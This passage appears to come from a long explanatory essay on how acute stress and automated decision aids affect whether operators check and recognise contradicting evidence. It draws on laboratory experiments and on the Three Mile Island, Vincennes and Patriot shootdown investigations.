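Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants in a meta-analysis. They grouped the tasks by three mental functions. Working memory tasks require people to hold and update information, and cognitive flexibility tasks require them to switch between rules. Inhibition tasks require them to hold back a habitual action (response inhibition) or ignore distracting information (cognitive inhibition). The researchers also analyzed these two types of inhibition separately.

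The effects below are differences between stressed and unstressed people in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning that stress did harm.

| Function | Average effect of stress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Inhibition overall | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.09 |
| Response inhibition | +0.30 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
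| Cognitive inhibition | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |

An effect of −0.20 is small. It puts the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of unstressed people. The working memory result comes from 34 studies and the flexibility result from only six.

The effect on working memory was −0.30 when the task put a heavy load on memory and −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the load was lighter. One common task asks whether the current item matches the one shown a set number of items earlier, and the researchers counted three or more items back as a heavy load. In *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress*, the interview did not change performance on a version that went only two items back, which fits this pattern. Comparing an alarm with one gauge that plainly reads "normal" puts a light load on memory, but the load is much heavier for a pilot who has to compare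 speed, temperature and oil pressure across two engines and remember how each was changing.

The harm to working memory was also greater with more severe stressors and in studies that scored higher for precision, meaning that they excluded smokers, people on medication and other sources of noise. When Roos and colleagues called for more rigor in this research, Shields and Yonelinas (2018) agreed and noted that precision had predicted the effects on both working memory and flexibility. However, the precision score also went up with the severity of the stressor, which supplies 4 of the 11 points in their example of an ideal study. Some of the apparent benefit of careful methods may therefore come from stronger stress.

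The estimated effect for heavy loads and high-scoring studies together was −0.52, or about the 30th percentile. The size of a study's cortisol response did not predict how much working memory suffered.

The results for inhibition are much less secure. Dang (2017), in a commentary on the meta-analysis, argued that it had put many of the tasks in the wrong category. In five of the studies filed under cognitive inhibition, people repeated a list in the order they heard or saw it, which most psychologists would call a memory test. In four others, people responded to most items but held back on a rare one, which looks like response inhibition. When Dang moved those four to the response inhibition category, the benefit to response inhibition shrank from 0.30 to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Only two of the studies left under cognitive inhibition clearly measured it, and their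 small effects were in opposite directions.

Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original categories with earlier research. He argued that repeating a list depends heavily on not getting distracted, and that the disputed holding-back task correlates with tests of sustained attention but not with standard tests of response inhibition. He also showed that stress affected the disputed task much as it affected the other cognitive inhibition tasks. That last argument is weak, because sorting tasks by how stress affects them makes it more likely that stress will appear to affect the two categories differently. He still agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition is undecided.

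Chajut and Algom's study was among the best evidence that stress helps people ignore irrelevant information, but both Dang and the original meta-analysis classed its Stroop task as response inhibition. Its effect of 0.61 was the largest in that category. The meta-analysis can't settle whether attention narrows, because it could report that stress makes people worse at ignoring distractions while counting a study that found the opposite as evidence about holding back actions.

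The dispute leaves the working memory result mostly intact. Dang adds that stress had almost no effect (−0.06) in the five list-repeating studies. People may be able to store information under stress and have trouble only when they need to do something with it. If so, the pilot would remember that the alarm was for the left engine but struggle to work out whether the readings agree.

A common explanation for why stress impairs working memory is that chemicals released under stress disrupt the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that supports working memory, and control passes to more automatic responses. Evidence from brain injuries and scans links the prefrontal cortex to working memory in humans, but it is less certain that stress harms memory by disrupting this area. Doroc and colleagues cite a 2009 brain-imaging study by Qin and colleagues, in which stress reduced memory-related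 activity in part of the prefrontal cortex but people performed at least as well as before. Less activity there therefore does not necessarily mean worse thinking. Doses of cortisol also don't reproduce the effects of stress, which is a problem for the popular idea that cortisol causes the disruption.

### A packing problem under stress

Reading instruments in an emergency requires attention and memory together. Doroc and colleagues tested both with a packing problem. Participants saw eight items, each with a weight and a value, and had to decide whether any combination would fit within a weight limit and still reach a target value. They had up to 40 seconds to think and then 3 seconds to answer yes or no. They could not move or mark anything on the screen, so they had to solve the problem in their heads.

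The 42 participants, mostly university students, each had the stressful interview on one day and a mild version on another. They solved 72 problems each time.

To set the difficulty, the researchers took the difference between the target and the highest achievable value, and divided it by the total value of all the items. A small ratio means a hard problem, because many combinations come close. In the paper's example, the limit is 80 kg and the target is $158. The best combination weighs 75 kg and is worth $165, and the eight items together are worth $224. The ratio is 7 ÷ 224, or about 0.03, so the problem is hard. With the same items and a target of $142, the ratio would be about 0.10, and the problem would be easy. Participants got about 90% of the easy problems right and 69% of the hard ones.

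The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of additional cortisol, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.1. The researchers found no larger drop on hard problems in this group, though they had expected one. In the full sample, the drop was concentrated in the hard problems, but this pattern disappeared when they used another measure of cortisol or compared the two days.

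The study was not designed to create time pressure, but participants used the full 40 seconds on 36% of problems, and slightly more often when their cortisol was higher. The researchers split the results after the fact by whether participants had run out of time. When they had, accuracy was 4.5 points lower for each standard deviation increase in cortisol. When they answered sooner, it was 0.7 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

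Most of the drop in accuracy came from people wrongly answering no. On problems that had a solution, stressed participants who ran out of time gave the right answer in only 57% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same tendency to answer no helped them on problems without a solution. They seem to have assumed that no solution existed when they had not found one.

This split can't show that time pressure made stress more harmful. Everyone had the same 40 seconds, and people ran out of time partly because they found a problem confusing, which would also make them get it wrong. Stress may also have changed which problems people got stuck on. The researchers found no significant difference between the two days in the types of problem that timed out, which is some evidence against this, but two problems of the same type can still differ. An experiment that assigned short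 and long deadlines at random would show whether time pressure makes stress more harmful.

The paper concludes that acute stress impairs people's ability to decide correctly, and treats the role of time pressure as exploratory. In the popular summary, *Stressed and rushed?* (2026), Doroc writes that stress had little or no effect until it was combined with time pressure. This makes an unplanned split by time pressure the main finding and presents a small, uncertain loss as no loss, although Doroc mentions that the combination was unplanned and that follow-up studies are under way. The summary also describes 42 participants without saying that the main results come from 27 of them. The paper's own conclusion is too broad, because according to its limitations section the results mostly concern rises in cortisol rather than stress in general.

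### Consultation and recognition

The packing experiment is the only one of these that tracked where people looked among several sources they needed. On the stressful day they looked at about a tenth of an item more per problem, whereas they should have looked at fewer items if stress lowered the consultation rate, *s*. When they were also running out of time, they seemed to spend less time on each look, but this result did not hold in a more careful analysis. The eye-tracking data covered only 30 people and were sensitive to which session came first, so even the direction of these small effects is uncertain.

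They still don't support the idea that stressed people stop consulting evidence. The Stroop and arrow tasks can't support it either, because the distracting word or arrow was always in view and nobody had to choose whether to consult it. Keinan's experiment remains better evidence that *s* falls, partly because the threat was still present while participants worked. In the packing problem, all eight items were on one screen and any of them could be part of the solution, so there was no obvious item to skip. A gauge on another panel is more like the options that Keinan's participants left unread than like one of these items.

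The evidence that stress lowers the recognition rate, *d*, is stronger, and it allows a rough estimate of the drop. Suppose that 90% of calm pilots who read the gauges would recognize that the gauges contradict the alarm, and that this ability follows a bell curve across pilots. If stress lowers every pilot's ability by 0.30 standard deviations, the effect for heavy memory loads, about 84% would recognize the contradiction. The figure would be about 78% with the largest estimate, 0.52, and about 89% with the effect for lighter loads.

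If the consultation rate stays at 0.8, the share of wrong alarms that pilots act on rises from 28% when calm to 33% under stress with a heavy load, or 38% on the largest estimate. Under stress with a light load, it rises only to 29%. A fall in *d* from 0.9 to 0.7, as in the earlier invented example, would require a shift of about 0.76 standard deviations, which is more than the meta-analysis found even where stress did the most harm.

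## What people check when an automated aid is wrong

The worked example assumed that a calm pilot consults the gauges 80% of the time and recognizes a contradiction 90% of the time. Since the early 1990s, researchers have measured what people do when an aid gives them bad advice, mostly without deliberately putting them under stress. Their results provide a baseline error rate, and stress can explain only the errors above it.

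### False engine warnings in flight simulators

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had flight crews handle engine trouble in a simulator. The automated monitor indicated that one engine was badly damaged, while the ordinary instruments indicated that it was the other. Of the crews with an electronic checklist, 75% followed the wrong recommendation and shut down the better engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist. The percentages don't show whether these crews ignored the instruments or read them and followed the checklist anyway.

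Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During one simulated flight, the pilots got a false warning of an engine fire. All of them shut the engine down, and 67% later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

Because of those false memories, researchers can't find out what pilots checked by asking them later. They also can't use this scenario to measure whether stress increases errors, because every pilot shut down the engine and frightened pilots could not have done worse. Some of the pilots may not have been calm to begin with, since a simulated fire could have alarmed them. Shutting down the engine wasn't necessarily careless either. Ignoring a real fire is usually much more dangerous than flying on one engine, so a pilot who checked and was still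 unsure could reasonably have shut it down.

### Students with an unreliable monitor

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid on a simplified flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

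The task ran on a NASA program called W/PANES, which divides a computer screen into quarters. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target in one quarter. They also had to press one button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, the last quarter displayed messages from an aid, which announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but said the map and gauges were always accurate.

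The students faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The events were therefore easy to notice for someone watching for them. The aid's failure to announce events was enough to produce omission errors in people who had no particular reason to be afraid.

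Commission errors were even more common. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

In Skitka's report, students without an aid outperformed those with one only when the aid failed, but the abstract of the 1999 paper gives the result without this condition. Of the 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84, because the aid was usually right and helped its users catch events they would otherwise have missed.

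Students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were appropriate, when the true figure was 94%, so an exaggerated belief in its accuracy can't explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had delegated the job to an aid they knew was imperfect. The joystick also kept students busy, and a wrong button press had no serious consequences for them, so ignoring the gauges may have been a sensible way to get through the session.

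### Failing to look or discounting what they saw

Skitka wanted to find out whether people who follow wrong instructions have failed to look at the gauges or have discounted them. In this study, 70 other students read a description of an emergency in which a computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. Each student chose 18 times which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the two sources.

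These students showed no significant preference between the computer and the gauges when both were equally reliable, which suggests that people don't discount gauges because they prefer computers. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. A similar test with 69 students and an overheating car gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had followed wrong instructions because they failed to check.

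The averages hide differences between students, some of whom consistently leaned toward the computer and others toward the gauges. A more serious problem is that every student got a written description of exactly what the gauges indicated. A pilot has to look at a gauge, take in the reading and realize that it conflicts with the alarm. Skitka's scenarios removed all of those steps, so they couldn't show whether someone had looked at a gauge without taking in the reading.

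### A simulator that records every reading

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. It resembles control-room work, where machinery mostly runs itself and an operator steps in when something fails. Researchers have also run versions of it with people who were exposed to noise or short of sleep, but Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used neither condition in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

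A fault in the simulation proceeds like this:

1. Something breaks, such as a valve in the oxygen supply. A red warning light comes on and a clock starts counting the time since the fault, although there is no deadline.
2. The aid displays a diagnosis.
3. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. These are hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each one stays visible for ten seconds. The computer logs every click.
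4. The operator sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the operator controls the affected system by hand in the meantime.
5. If the order was right, the light turns green. If it was wrong, the light stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the system by hand until a correct repair is complete.

The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

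The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to check each diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two adjustments to the system to see how it responded. The researchers could then compare the log with this list to see whether someone had opened everything they needed before sending the repair order.

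In two AutoCAMS experiments that Bahner, Manzey and their colleagues published in 2008, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not opened all the readings needed to check it. This fits Skitka's conclusion that commission errors come from a failure to check.

### Readings that people opened but did not take in

The 2012 experiments gave a different result. In the first, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to diagnose every fault by hand. They then gave 42 of them an aid, told them it was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid was right about 18 faults and then wrong about one.

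Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only seven of them had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings weren't especially hard to interpret.

The time students spent on each reading suggests that those who missed the aid's error kept up the routine of checking without paying attention to what they found. When the aid was right, they spent as long on each reading as the students who would later catch the error. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. If they had noticed that the readings contradicted the aid and weighed one against the other, they would probably have slowed down too.

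The students who noticed the contradiction may have slowed down only after noticing it, so the extra time doesn't explain why they noticed. A few other students may have seen the contradiction and dismissed it at once. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been.

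This time 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened everything they needed to check it. Only one of the five could correctly report the contradictory readings, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Three of the others said the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much too low, but it would have been normal if the aid had been right.

These three resemble the pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of fire. They may never have taken in the flow rate, or they may have misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. The questions came immediately, so a distorted memory is less likely but still possible. The evidence also comes from very few people. Still, only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings, so forgetting was uncommon among people who had understood what they saw.

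### Estimating *s* and *d*

The click logs allow separate estimates of the consultation rate, *s*, and the recognition rate, *d*. Suppose a person counts as having consulted the independent source only if they opened every necessary reading. In the first experiment, seven of the 42 students with an aid are known to have missed at least one, so *s* was at most 35 in 42. Of those 35, at least 11 accepted the diagnosis anyway. If none of the 11 had recognized the contradiction, *d* was at most 24 in 35.

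| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every necessary reading | Highest possible *s* | Highest possible *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 42 | 11 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Second | 11 of 88 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The second experiment's *d* counts the student who could report the contradiction as having recognized it. He did not reject the aid's output, contrary to the formula's assumption that people who recognize a contradiction will. All four values are upper limits because some students may have caught the error without opening everything.

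In the first experiment, students under no induced stress had a recognition rate about as low as the 0.7 assigned to the frightened pilot in the hypothetical example. The share who accepted the wrong diagnosis would have fallen from 43% to about 31% if everyone had opened every reading, and to about 17% if everyone had understood the readings they did open. Failing to recognize the contradiction was therefore the bigger problem in that experiment, although in the second, failing to consult the readings was slightly more common among those who made the error.

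Memory overload probably doesn't explain the low recognition rate, because students with an aid reported less workload than students without one but did worse on this fault. The aid itself seems to have made people less attentive to the evidence, so researchers can't assume that stress is the cause when stressed operators misread gauges.

### When it makes sense not to check

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling operators complacent whenever they miss a failure. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes his complaint that calling them complacent blames them for problems that often lie in the design of the automation. He also made a mathematical argument. If a system fails once a month, an operator who checks it every few seconds will get nothing else done. Even an operator who checks at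 the best possible rate will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator checked too little.

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki therefore proposed comparing how often operators check with an optimal rate. An operator who matches that rate is "eutactic", and only one who checks less is complacent. The AutoCAMS researchers adopted this approach by listing the necessary readings in advance, so they can identify incomplete checking even when the aid is right.

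Their list does not fully answer Moray, because it identifies what a person needs to know to be sure, and finding all of that out may not be worthwhile. In the first 2012 experiment, the aid was wrong about one fault in 19. If each check meant opening three readings for four seconds each, checking all 19 diagnoses would take 228 seconds and prevent one wrong repair order. Checking would save time only if the wrong order wasted more than 228 seconds, and a student might reasonably doubt that it did. However, the researchers had told students to check every diagnosis, and in a real capsule a reliable oxygen supply would matter much more than four minutes of work.

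The students did save time sensibly in one way, by opening fewer of the useful but nonessential readings as the session went on while still opening about 93% of the essential ones. This is attentional narrowing by definition, since they were using a smaller range of cues. It came from practice rather than fear, and it didn't make their diagnoses less accurate as long as the aid was right.

Moray's objection applies less well to the 11 students who opened every reading and missed the contradiction. They took the time to open the readings, so at most they saved the mental effort of comparing them with the diagnosis. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon similarly suggested that operators with heavy workloads might knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to keep their mental resources for other tasks.

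People can also miss things because of an aid they don't trust. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays and found that it led some readers to make more errors on some cases, even when they said they mistrusted it. One possible reason is that a more sensitive program produces more false marks. A reader who spends time ruling out each one has less time to search the rest of the image, and may miss a cancer without relying on the program.

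### A model of where people look

Wickens and his colleagues developed a model that predicts which sources of information people look at from four factors. Salience is how conspicuous a source is, and effort is what it costs to reach. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks they are to find new information there, and value is how much that information matters to the task. In a simple version,

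attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Suppose a pilot has an alarm directly ahead and an oil-pressure gauge on another panel. The scores below are invented.

| Source | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Gauge | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the pilot divides their attention in proportion to attraction, the gauge gets 3/10 of it, or 30%, even though it has the higher value. Moving the gauge next to the alarm would cut the effort to zero and raise its share to 5/12, or 42%. Raising its expectancy from 1 to 3 instead, perhaps by letting the pilot experience a false alarm, would increase its share by the same amount.

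Stress could affect several parts of the model. Easterbrook's hypothesis doesn't specify whether a frightened pilot would give more weight to salience or to value. In this example, if stress doubled the weight of effort, the gauge's share would fall to 1 in 8, even if everything seemed as conspicuous and important as before. If stress doubled the weight of salience instead, the gauge's share would fall only to 29%, because the gauge is somewhat conspicuous too. Other scores could give a different result. A researcher would therefore have to vary the four factors separately to find out how stress changes where people look.

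The model describes where people look, so it applies to the consultation rate. It explains little about why someone would look at a gauge and fail to take in the reading.

### What made people check more

Seeing the aid fail changed checking more clearly than anything else the AutoCAMS researchers tried. In the second 2012 experiment, half the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. When it made another at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The students who had seen the early mistake also checked more of the readings needed to verify correct diagnoses (97% rather than 92%).

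Students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply after its early mistake and recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. Even after these ratings recovered, the students kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people check.

In their 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Manzey combined these observations into a single account. In their account, each correct output builds trust and makes checking seem less necessary. People check less, nothing bad happens, and they check less again. After a failure, they check more. How far checking declines depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Competing tasks are an important part of the situation, because an aid frees people to attend to something else.

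The later experiment supports the part of this account that concerns failures, but gives less support to the other part. The account predicts that students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses would be more careless than students who had seen only five, but similar numbers accepted the wrong diagnosis (five and six out of 44). A two-hour session may be too short for the gradual change that people undergo over years with a reliable system.

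Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. When the aid was right, they completed 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest. The drop was greatest among students whose aid would carry out the repair itself once they approved it. They usually opened the readings but skipped the adjustments that would have shown whether the diagnosis was correct. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, people with a highly automated aid spent longer checking than others, but that aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, so they had less to gain by hurrying.

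People have more reason to be right when they must answer for their decisions. In the false-fire study, Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may just have been more careful to begin with. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students. Holding students accountable for accuracy or overall performance, which both depended on checking, encouraged them to check and reduced their errors, but holding them accountable for response speed did not.

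In another experiment with the W/PANES task, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for some students, and told some that they must check every instruction. Neither reminder significantly reduced commission errors. Adding a second crew member whose job included watching the gauges did not significantly reduce them either, although that person also had a page of multiplication problems to do. Students who had omission and commission errors explained to them in advance followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

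Aids can also display a confidence level for each output. In a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, pilots used an aid that diagnosed where ice was forming on their aircraft. They responded better than unaided pilots when it was right and worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's handling that something didn't fit. In 2006, John McGuirl and Sarter gave some pilots a continuously updated display of such an aid's confidence and told others only its overall reliability. Pilots with the updated display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. The display showed them when a check was most likely to find an error, but the confidence level came from the aid itself, so it wouldn't help with errors the aid made with high confidence.

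## Three Mile Island, the Vincennes and the Patriot missile shootdowns

Students who sent a wrong repair order in AutoCAMS faced few consequences. Operators of a reactor, a warship and several missile batteries have made comparable mistakes with lives at stake. Official investigators later reconstructed much of what the operators' instruments had shown. They could often establish what evidence a crew had, whether anyone consulted it, and how much time there was, although they could not measure anyone's stress after the fact.

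### A light that showed a command

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened to release excess pressure and then stuck open. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that a signal had gone out to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the operators relied on the light and "did not heed other indications".

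That wording leaves open whether the operators never looked at the other indications or looked and explained them away. They did explain away the temperature of the valve's discharge pipe. Escaping coolant heats the pipe, so its temperature is evidence about the valve that doesn't depend on the light, and plant procedures required operators to shut a backup valve when the pipe got too hot. The operators knew the pipe was hot, but they later testified that a valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe usually ran hot, and that they expected it to stay hot for a while after the relief valve had opened. The second explanation should have become less convincing the longer the pipe stayed hot.

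Other contrary evidence came from the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the coolant under enough pressure to stay liquid. The coolant was turning to steam. System pressure was falling, which fits a leak, but the water level in the tank was high, which seemed to mean that there was plenty of water. The control room displayed pressure and temperature, but nothing indicated that the two together meant boiling. To recognize the leak, an operator had to combine the readings and know what they implied.

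The operators had been trained to watch the water level, and they worried about the system "going solid", or filling completely with water. When emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. A general habit of deferring to automation can't explain why the operators trusted a misleading light but overrode pumps that were working correctly.

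Narrowed attention might explain both if the water level was the operators' central cue. Their training had given it that importance before the accident, so nobody has to infer it from what they did that morning. A September 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant, which had equipment from the same supplier, supports this reading. The same kind of valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew shut the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. Shared training explains why both crews gave priority to the same gauge, which fear alone doesn't explain even if both were frightened.

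More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes at Three Mile Island, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off their scales, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Such conditions could frighten people, but they also add to workload and hide information even from calm people. The commission did not mention stress in its findings on the accident. It attributed the operators' confusion to poor training, unclear procedures, ignored warnings and the design of the control room. Most of the eight investigations reviewed in *Three Mile Island* (1980), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, also blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures.

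Lack of time is a weak explanation for an error that lasted two hours. Early decisions may have been hurried, but the operators had many later chances to revise them. Supervisors who took charge afterward were also slow to recognize the damage to the core. They might have been under stress too, but their slowness suggests the readings were hard for anyone at the plant to interpret.

### A climbing airliner that the crew reported as descending

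On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai along a designated commercial airway, as *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* describes.

The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and computers to track aircraft, recorded the flight correctly. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* describes data tapes that show the airliner climbing steadily and continuously sending an identification code in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. People in the ship's combat information center instead reported a Mode II code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, they also concluded the aircraft was descending toward them at a fighter's speed, when it was climbing and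 flying slowly.

The crew did try to cross-check the aircraft's identity. An officer had a sailor look for it in the published schedule of civilian flights, but the sailor failed to recognize the flight and reported no match. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the darkness of the room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's being late. These problems could have misled a calm reader too, and the failed check probably left the crew more confident that they were watching a fighter.

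The Vincennes destroyed the airliner seven minutes after detecting it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. His ship was fighting Iranian patrol boats at the time. A gun had jammed, an Iranian patrol plane had turned toward the ship, and Rogers had ordered a turn so hard that loose objects flew around the combat center.

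Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". This is the clearest statement about stress in any of these inquiries, and it lists three separate factors. Task fixation is close to attentional narrowing, but distortion is a different kind of error, because someone who reports a climbing aircraft as descending has considered its altitude and got the direction wrong.

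Before the Pentagon released the report, The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* relayed press accounts that left out Fogarty's "may have" and said the inquiry had found stress to be the cause. Senior officers and officials then added their own judgments, known as endorsements. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the secretary of defense approved Fogarty's findings only as modified by the endorsements. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, judged that the crew's errors, even taken together, were not decisive.

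If Crowe was right, stress could have caused every misreading without causing the shootdown. His view is hard to accept in full. The Los Angeles Times reported that the misreadings led Rogers to judge the aircraft a threat, and he would have had less reason to fire if he had known that it was climbing and sending a civilian code. But he might still have fired at an unidentified aircraft heading toward his ship in the middle of a battle, and no record can show what he would have done with accurate reports.

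The misreading of altitude is the part of the Vincennes case that best fits the laboratory evidence on memory. A person who sees altitude only as a changing number has to remember an earlier value and compare it with the current one to tell whether an aircraft is climbing. Someone following several aircraft while the ship heels over has to do this repeatedly. Stress seems to impair memory most under heavy loads, so it might well have made this comparison less reliable, though workload alone might have done the same.

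### The Tornado and a missile symbol

On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

The Tornado had begun its descent toward its base when a symbol on the Patriot battery's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They used the Patriot's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system to send the aircraft a radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer, got no reply, and fired in self-defense.

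The Patriot's software already treated the absence of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's IFF query repeated part of the reasoning behind the symbol and was not a fully independent cross-check. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the aircrew didn't know about it. The battery could have queried the aircraft in another mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

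A missing reply was also weak evidence in general that a target was a missile, because friendly aircraft often failed to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, concluded that the main IFF mode had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

The best independent source was the wider picture of the airspace, but the battery had poor access to it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them identify the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crew didn't have most of that information, so fear need not have been what kept them from using it.

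The crew's response also matched their training. The Ministry of Defence says that Patriot crews trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training covered general threats more than false alarms or the particular weapons Iraq had. The software's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that an aircraft making an ordinary descent could meet them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The inquiry's public summary doesn't mention stress.

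### Two batteries that agreed

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the summary US Central Command released. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which also labeled the jet a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and judged that the supposed missile was heading toward the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the command center ordered the launch.

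These operators had more than one source, and the sources agreed. How much that should have reassured them depends on why the batteries were wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each battery misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If their errors are unrelated, both will misclassify the same aircraft once in a million. If the same feature of an aircraft's flight causes both errors, they could be wrong together nearly once in 1,000, and the additional report would add almost no evidence. Central Command's summary didn't explain what caused the errors, so nobody can tell from it how independent the reports were.

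It also gives little basis for judging the role of time or stress. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as finding that the command center's staff "had to quickly launch" an interceptor, which implies time pressure.

The account that comes closest to describing narrowed attention in the Patriot cases is by a reporter named Riggs and is reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He walked into a command post and found the operators and officers "focused intently on their screens". A representative of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, then ran in shouting at them not to shoot. Riggs said the system had been showing missiles that didn't exist and labeling American aircraft as missiles. But watching the screens was the operators' job, so a calm crew would have looked the same to a visitor.

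### What a missile symbol was worth

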